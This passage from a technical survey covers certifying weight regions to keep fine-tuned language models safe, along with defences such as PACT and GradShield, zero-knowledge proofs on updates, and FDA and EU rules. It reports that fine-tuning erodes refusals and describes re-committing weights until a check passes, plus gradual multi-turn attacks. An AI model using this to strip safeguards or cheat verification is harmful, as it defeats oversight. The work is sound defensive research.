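The spillover theorem assumes that the model fits the new examples perfectly, but a certified region may prevent this. In the linear example, suppose the output on (0.8, 0.6) may move by at most 0.2. If each weight can change by up to r in either direction, the worst shift is 1.4r, so r is about 0.14 for the largest safe box. Gradient descent stops at (0.14, 0), where the protected output has shifted by only 0.11, but the output on (1, 0) has risen by only 0.14 instead of 1.

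A slanted strip containing all updates that shift the protected output by at most 0.2 would allow more learning. If the developer projects each step onto this strip, training moves along its edge to (1, −1), which achieves the whole edit with a shift of exactly 0.2. In a deep network, such a region is difficult to find and certify.

The curved path does not invalidate a certified region either. In the first safety example, where the loss is 4s², a box that keeps s between −0.05 and 0.05 limits the loss to 0.01 for any path and any length of training. With the loss 4(s + a²/2)², the proof has to cover every combination of a and s in the box, so the box must restrict both weights. Keeping s within ±0.025 and a within ±0.22 is enough to hold the loss below 0.01. Fine-tuning then has to stop at a = 0.22, although it could have continued along the curve s = −a²/2 without losing any safety.

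## What could be proved about a fine-tuned language model

To certify a region of weights for a chat model, a developer would first have to specify what every model in the region must do. People easily understand a requirement such as refusing to help with dangerous requests, but the developer must put it in a form that a program can evaluate before a verifier can check it. The developer could write it as a list of prompts, a distribution of prompts, a classifier's verdict or a rule over all text, but each version leaves something out.

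### Four versions of "refuses dangerous requests"

A list of prompts that the model must refuse does not cover rewordings of those prompts or any other dangerous request. Some dangerous requests also span several prompts. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes conversations that begin with a general question for a security audit and narrow step by step to a working attack, although each message may look harmless by itself.

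The choice of prompt list can also change whether fine-tuning appears to have made a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one collection and more on another.

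A specification based on a distribution covers prompts that nobody listed. But someone has to choose the distribution, and the statistical limits described earlier permit some failures and do not hold against attackers.

Both versions still need a way to decide whether a reply is acceptable. A classifier makes this exact, since its label is a fixed function of the text, but the proof would then be about the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones. For example, when Vishnubhotla's team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, it began to answer safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm.

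Classifiers also measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a classifier that detects whether a model complied with a request. As they trained a small Llama model, its harmfulness score often fell while its compliance score rose. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, and it can still be harmful if it contains a refusal followed by usable instructions.

A rule over all text would need a definition of "dangerous". The same question about a poison could come from a nurse or a murderer, and the text may not show which. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, they agreed with its label on 78 of 100. Exact rules exist for narrower matters, such as never printing a certain password, but a developer can enforce those with a guard on the output, without verifying the weights.

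### OpenAI's Model Spec relies on judgement

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version as covering every reason a model should refuse. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

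Harm minimization includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The boundaries could become specifications if someone defined them precisely enough. Foreseeable consequences are harder to specify because they depend on facts outside the conversation, such as who is asking and what that person will do next.

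In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. A capable model may still be able to infer what OpenAI would want in those cases, but a verifier cannot, because a proof requires a definite answer for every case it covers.

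### What researchers have proved so far

Researchers have proved properties of language models and their parts, but these properties are much narrower than refusing dangerous requests.

| Work | Model | Property | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Thakur | BERT, about 110 million weights | 66 sentences keep their correct label under tiny changes to the numbers that represent them | One edited model |
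| *WARP* | DistilBERT, about 66 million weights | Every repaired sentence gets the correct label with a margin | One edited model |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Linear classifiers on frozen embeddings | Accuracy on the old task stays above a minimum | Every classifier in a box |
| *Behavioral Capacity Certificates* | Quantized language models | Predictions on a reference set stay the same | Every combination of the certified edits |
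| Chittepu and colleagues | Language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights | The average harm score stays below a limit, with a stated chance of error | One finished model |

The certificates for quantized models come closest to an advance guarantee for fine-tuning, but they cover only selected edits and the prompts in the reference set. The BERT proofs cover infinitely many inputs, but hardly any of these inputs correspond to real text, and the proofs usually leave out paraphrases.

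### What a proof about one reply would need

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, as the grid-world policies scored actions, and greedy decoding always adds the one with the highest score.

Suppose the old model refuses a listed prompt, and no update in the class can change any token's score by more than ε at any step of that refusal. If the chosen token always scores more than 2ε above every other token, every updated model gives the same refusal word for word. The first token cannot change, so the second step starts from the same text, and the same argument applies to each later token.

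If fine-tuning changes only the output matrix, the earlier calculation for the last layer gives the limit. Suppose each row of the matrix, which holds the weights for one token, changes by at most a length δ, and the vector of values from the earlier layers always has length at most 50. Then each score changes by at most 50δ, and the lead of one score over another shrinks by at most 100δ. If the smallest lead is 0.5, every update with δ below 0.005 is safe. This calculation doesn't apply when LoRA changes every layer.

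Requiring identical wording also rejects harmless updates. If the score for "can't" is only 0.01 higher than for "cannot", a tiny update can swap them, although both begin a refusal. A looser specification would require checking every acceptable wording, and the number of wordings can grow with each token.

Chat models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. If an update changes every score by at most ε, whatever text came before, no token's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(2ε). The probability of any set of replies of up to T tokens can then grow by at most a factor of

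e^(2εT).

For ε = 0.01 and T = 200, this factor is about 55. If the old model gave a dangerous reply to some prompt once in a million attempts, the new one would do so at most 55 times in a million. For ε = 0.05, the factor is about 500 million, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound in *SPoRt* grows with the length of a robot's task for the same reason.

### Why no proof can promise zero harm

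In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A model that samples from all tokens can therefore produce any text up to its length limit, including harmful text. This is true whatever the weights are, so a specification that requires zero probability of harmful text can't be proved before or after fine-tuning.

Dutt and colleagues state this more generally. They call training support-preserving if it leaves every previously possible output possible. Such training multiplies the probability of each harmful output by some positive factor, so their total probability stays above zero. For example, if 10% of a model's replies to a prompt are harmful and training divides the odds of a harmful reply by e¹⁰ (about 22,000), about 1 in 200,000 replies will still be harmful.

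This argument is compatible with a proof that the probability is below one in a million, or that a class of updates keeps it there. It does not apply when the decoding method removes options. Greedy decoding, for example, gives a single reply to each prompt, so all other replies have a probability of zero.

Dutt and colleagues go further and argue that some harm must also get past any filter that can query the model only a limited number of times. This is false as stated, because their formal definition allows a filter that answers every prompt with the same fixed refusal, which makes no queries and lets no harm through. If the filter must return one of the model's own replies, some risk remains because all the sampled replies could be harmful, but that risk may be tiny. For example, if 10% of replies are harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly, the chance that 16 independent samples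 are all harmful is 10⁻¹⁶.

Their theorem based on cryptography avoids this problem. It compares a filter with an ideal one that removes every harmful reply and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are artificial cases in which no fast filter comes close to this ideal. A filter that always refuses doesn't come close, because it discards every useful reply too. The theorem therefore limits how well a fast filter can combine safety with usefulness, but it does not show that some harm is unavoidable.

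The experiments used a filter that samples up to 64 replies and returns the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. With Llama-3.2-3B, the share of harmful outputs fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. With a Nemotron model of 120 billion weights, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. The researchers call the remaining harm a "harm floor", but the larger model's rate was still falling at the last measurement. They also judged harm by keywords and caution that the measured floors are not definitive lower bounds.

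### Constraining the tokens that begin a refusal

Several defences try to keep a model safe through fine-tuning without proving anything about the result. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) constrain the probabilities of about 50 tokens. They select the tokens whose probability in replies to harmful prompts rises most from a base model to the chat model built on it, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant".

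During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty when the probabilities of these tokens drift from those of the original chat model. Harmful training examples weaken this signal, because the original model is less likely to refuse once a harmful reply has begun. PACT therefore mixes in the probabilities the original model produces when given only the reply so far, without the prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained each model on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The table gives task accuracy, then the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Safe LoRA is the projection method described earlier.

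| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 81.7%, 94.5% | 73.7%, 44.5% | 80.9%, 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9%, 95.0% | 91.1%, 95.0% | 89.1%, 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 75.6%, 87.0% | 72.9%, 9.0% | 75.8%, 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 75.7%, 86.0% | 78.7%, 57.0% | 79.8%, 14.5% |

PACT did best on every model, but Qwen and Gemma still ended up less safe than before training, when attacks succeeded 7% of the time on Qwen and 0% on Gemma.

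On the news task, most of the reduction in successful attacks came from adding the probabilities computed without the prompt. A penalty on all tokens left 73% of attacks successful. Restricting it to the 50 safety tokens reduced this only to 69%, giving the more important tokens more weight reduced it to 51.5%, and adding the probabilities computed without the prompt reduced it to 10.5%. The penalty appears to compare only the relative probabilities of the 50 tokens. If so, fine-tuning could make all of them ten times less likely without raising the penalty.

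### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove the training examples that make a model less safe. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests its safety. If the model fails, the method scores each example by how far a training step on it would shift the model from starting its reply to a harmful prompt with "I", as in "I cannot", towards starting with "Sure". It then drops the examples with the worst scores and trains again from the original model. If no attempt passes, it rejects the dataset.

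After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 openly harmful examples, 98% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded. GradShield reduced this to 1%, and removing the examples that Llama Guard flagged reduced it to 7%. GradShield's advantage over Llama Guard was larger with 100 examples that shift the model's identity but contain nothing openly harmful. Attacks then succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield. When harmful examples made up 90% of the data, 25% of attacks still succeeded after two rounds of filtering.

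Hu and colleagues prove that gradients averaged over the weights that training passes through approximate the effect of leaving out an example. This theorem doesn't guarantee a safe model. In practice, their method uses only the starting weights and a single harmful prompt. They also assume that the safety test is a gold standard, and they exclude hidden triggers and harmful data written in code.

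Some harmless training examples weaken safety more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing 3,000 examples from 15,000 harmless instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples, and to 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median size.

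Bach and colleagues explain this with a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which attacks rarely succeed. They measured it by testing the model along 100 random directions, which does not certify the region. Fine-tuning does not move the weights in random directions, and the tests do not show how often attacks succeed between the points tested.

Another approach, in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026), gives more weight to training examples that are close to a small trusted set and far from a collection of harmful ones.

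### Which safety behaviours last

How a model learned to be safe may affect how long it stays safe. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argued that models learn and lose stock refusals easily because they give nearly the same reply to very different prompts. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts began with the same few words. In a test on the output layer, the gradient from training on a stock refusal was about as large as the gradient from training on an arbitrary fixed sentence, and eight times as large as the gradient from training on a reply that fitted the prompt.

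Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reply by training three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They paired the harmful instructions with either stock refusals or replies that explained why the specific request was harmful. They then trained each model on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after this last step.

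| Model | Stock refusals | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Explanations gave safer models than stock refusals at both stages, though none of the models stayed safe by any ordinary standard. For Llama, the safety also lasted better with explanations, as the harmful share rose by 26 points instead of 38. For Qwen, the whole advantage was present before the last step, after which the harmful share rose slightly more with explanations than with stock refusals.

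A second experiment used a different training method, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. One version of Mistral trained this way gave harmful replies to only 0.06% of the test prompts. After further training on harmless instructions, that rate rose to 75.4%, so the low initial rate did not predict how much the next update would change the model's behavior.

### Why safety scores need a measure of capability

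Fine-tuning can leave a model too incoherent to give useful instructions for an attack, or change it so little that it keeps its old safety score. In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on the new task, as a developer would, and report safety alongside it. They also recommended measuring whether replies to safety prompts are coherent.

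In their tests, harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell. Task accuracy was usually highest after the fifth and last pass, and by then both models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A study that stopped after one pass might therefore report a loss of safety in a model that no developer would have released.

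Their results for Safe LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B show why the two scores should be read together. The original model solved 45.9% of the mathematics problems and gave harmful replies to 5.1% of the safety prompts.

| Version | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful replies | Science: accuracy | Science: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Safe LoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |
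| Safe LoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On mathematics, the safest version of Safe LoRA learned little, while the most accurate version kept most of the learning and was still fairly safe. On science, the most accurate version was less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) found that researchers had tested over 60% of 24 defences on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. For example, Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues each applied Safe LoRA to Llama-3.1-8B after training the model on school mathematics with about 10% harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 9% of the time in the first study and 98% in the second, but the studies used different harmful examples, learning rates and safety tests.

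Even a perfect score guarantees little. PACT's 0% failure rate for Llama on HarmBench seems to come from 200 prompts, since all the rates in that test are multiples of 0.5%. If those prompts were a random sample of the requests the model will face, zero failures in 200 would show with 99.9% confidence only that the model fails on less than 3.4% of such requests. HarmBench is not such a sample, and the same model failed on about 1% of prompts in another collection.

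## Showing others that an update stayed within its limits

A safety guarantee for a region of weights applies only if the weights stay inside that region. Regulators, customers and the public usually cannot see the weights, so they need another way to check whether an update stayed inside the region.

### Who can enforce a limit on the weights

Developers who train their own model decide whether to apply projection. An inspector who has the weights and the box can check that the model stayed inside the box by comparing each weight with its two limits. For a model with eight billion weights, this takes 16 billion comparisons, which a computer can make in minutes. The inspector also has to recompute the box's certificate or trust it. Outsiders who don't have the weights have to take the developer's word that the model stayed inside the box.

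Some developers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading training examples to an online service. The developer's servers change the weights and run the new model, so the developer can still enforce projection. The customer cannot get around it by choosing harmful data, because the guarantee holds for any dataset. This protection ends if the service lets the customer download the weights.

Nothing enforces projection on a downloaded model. Its new owner can delete the code that clips the weights or remove a guard built into the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues list enforceable terms of use among the possible benefits of certified regions. A region could give such terms a precise limit and help show that someone broke them, but it could not prevent violations. A hospital or hosting platform could refuse modified models that arrive without evidence that they stayed inside the region,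 but someone who runs a model privately does not have to show evidence to anyone.

### Proving a limit without revealing the weights

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to prove that an update stayed within a limit while keeping the weights secret. The original provider publishes a commitment to the base weights W₀, and the fine-tuner publishes one to the new weights W*. A commitment is a short code that binds its publisher to specific weights without revealing them. The fine-tuner then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the difference Δ = W* − W₀ obeys the limit, which reveals nothing else about Δ. As with proof-carrying code, the recipient only has to run a checker. The recipient chooses the limit, which can apply to the size of the update, its rank or the number of weights it changes.

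To test the size, the protocol gives each weight change a random plus or minus sign and adds up the results. If Δ has the two entries 3 and 4, its size is 5 and the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7. The average of the squared sums is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25, which is the square of the size, so larger updates tend to give larger sums. The fine-tuner does this with N sets of random signs and proves that every sum lies between −τ and τ, where

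τ = ε√(2 ln(2N/β)).

Here ε is the permitted size and β a permitted chance of error. With N = 40 and β = 0.5%, the values in the paper's tests, τ is about 4.4ε, which is too lenient. If an update is 1.5 times the permitted size and spread over many weights, each sum exceeds τ with a probability of only about 0.3%, so the update passes all 40 checks about 87% of the time. Shang and colleagues report rejecting 498 of 500 such updates, which does not follow from the test as printed. Their proof sketch treats an upper bound on the chance of a large sum as a lower bound. An update would have to be nearly three times the permitted size to be caught 99.5% of the time. A stricter test would limit the average squared sum. With 200 sets of signs, a limit of 1.5ε² would separate updates of size ε from those of size 1.5ε with less than one error in 1,000.

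Even a correct test with a 0.5% chance of error would be open to cheating, because the prototype derives its random signs from the proof's earlier messages, which include the commitments. A dishonest fine-tuner can commit to the same weights again with fresh randomness to get new signs, and repeat this until the update passes, which would take about 200 attempts on average. Recipients can prevent this by choosing the signs themselves after the fine-tuner has committed to the weights.

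The rank test turns a matrix into a polynomial. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) becomes

1 + 2X + 2Y + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y).

The matrix has rank one, so it can be written as a single product of a polynomial in X and a polynomial in Y. A matrix of rank r needs a sum of r such products. The fine-tuner commits to the factors before learning a random point (x, y), then proves that both sides of the equation are equal there. If the 4 in the matrix were a 5, the matrix would have rank two and the two sides would differ by xy, so the check would fail unless x or y were zero. For matrices with up to 4,096 rows and columns, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

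This equality has to be exact, so rounding can make an update that stayed within its limits fail the test. If someone adds a LoRA update BA to the base weights and rounds the results to 16 bits, the difference between the stored weights and the base weights will generally have full rank because of rounding errors. The fine-tuner would have to store the update separately, or the test would have to allow a small remainder.

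To show how many weights changed, the fine-tuner commits to a list of the changed positions and the change at each one. The protocol multiplies each weight by a random number, adds up the results for the old and new models, and checks that the declared changes account for the difference between the two totals. If the fine-tuner leaves a change off the list, this check almost always fails.

The table gives the costs for one block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights.

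| Limit | Proof size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, with 40 sums | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 s |
| Rank of at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 s |
| At most 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 s |

A general-purpose proof system produced a 192-byte proof of the size limit, but this took about 11 hours. Shang and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8. They set a rank limit for the attention matrices, a size limit for the feedforward layers and a limit of 200 changed weights for the token embedding. The combined proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of changes. The prototype only simulates part of the cryptography, so these times are better evidence of how computing time grows than of how fast a finished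 system would be.

Shang and colleagues also prove that a short proof is impossible for updates without such structure, for instance when up to a fifth of the weights may change anywhere. This theorem covers only proofs that must withstand a cheater with unlimited computing power, so it does not rule out short proofs that rely on cryptographic assumptions, as the 192-byte proof does.

### Connecting the proof to safety

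All these proofs show only that an update belongs to a class. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and even a small or low-rank update can change unrelated behaviour. To conclude that the new model is safe, an outsider also needs a theorem that the model still meets the specification after any update in the class.

No useful theorem of this kind can cover all low-rank updates or all updates to a few weights, because neither limit restricts the size of the changes. In the toy network, changing the output weight on h₂ from −1 to −10 is a rank-one update to a single weight, but it lowers y to −18 at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0. A limit on rank or on the number of changed weights must therefore be combined with a limit on size.

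The missing theorem already exists for updates to the last layer. By the earlier calculation, y stays above −3 after any change to the two output weights with a combined size of up to 0.22, measured the same way Shang and colleagues measure size. The fine-tuner would prove that the last layer's update is within this limit and reuse the original commitments for the other layers to show that they have not changed. With the size test as printed, the recipient would need to set ε well below the certified limit.

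Certified boxes are harder to connect to a size limit. Suppose each weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 block may move by up to 0.001. The box then contains updates as large as about 4.1, but a size limit guarantees that an update stays inside the box only if the limit is 0.001 or less. A proof that each weight lies between its own two limits would avoid rejecting larger updates that the box allows, but it would have to cover nearly 17 million weights in this block alone. The general-purpose system took 11 hours for a simpler check, which suggests that this proof would be slow to produce.

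The proof covers only the committed weights, so a company could commit to one model and run another. Shang and colleagues mention systems such as zkML, which prove that a stated computation ran correctly. Such a proof could link each answer to the committed weights.

### Medical devices: approval for planned changes

Regulators already approve some changes before developers make them. A 2022 US law lets a manufacturer change a medical device without a new application if the change follows a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current edition August 2025) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

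The FDA's 2024 edition recommends a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The protocol has to state the acceptance criteria in advance. It should test the intended improvement and any other specifications the change might affect, and compare the new version with both the previous version and the original device. Comparing it with the original can reveal losses that build up over many small updates. A manufacturer that cannot resolve a failed test has to record the failure and leave the change out. Departing from an authorized plan can lead to seizure of the device or a court order.

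A formal certificate could provide part of this evidence. The guidance suggests that manufacturers set boundaries or "guardrails" for automatic updates, and a certified box is an exact boundary of this kind. The certificate would also support the claim that the device still meets its old specifications. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may propose other methods that satisfy the law.

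However, the certificate would not replace the tests. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a skin-lesion classifier to accept images from a new camera. A box certified on images from the old camera guarantees nothing about images from the new one, and it cannot show that the update improves the device. The FDA also wants test data kept separate from training and tuning data, and generally collected at different sites. The algorithm by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, as printed, computes the box from the training data, so it would need a fresh test sample. The plan must still cover matters outside the network, including hardware, labelling and how users learn about updates.

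Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 had a plan. The study found all four elements it looked for, including the list of changes and the protocol, in only 72% of the plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

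### The European Union: planned changes and modified models

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include those that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

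This documentation has to explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant. A certified box with projection would suit this well, since it defines exactly which weights are allowed and guarantees a minimum level of performance for all of them. But a certificate could be only part of the documentation, because the Act also has requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, which limits on the weights do not address.

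It is not yet clear how much evidence authorities will expect. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The EU has also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

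General-purpose models, including large language models, come under different rules. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. Fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model under the Commission's guidelines, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

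This test relies on a record or estimate of the computing used, so a certificate about the weights would not affect the result. The amount of computing is also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities. Guo and colleagues undid most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on only 100 ordinary instructions. If each instruction had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take an eight-billion-weight model about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. The lowest threshold Freshfields gives for cases where the original model's computing is unknown is a third of 10²³ operations, about 14 million times as much.
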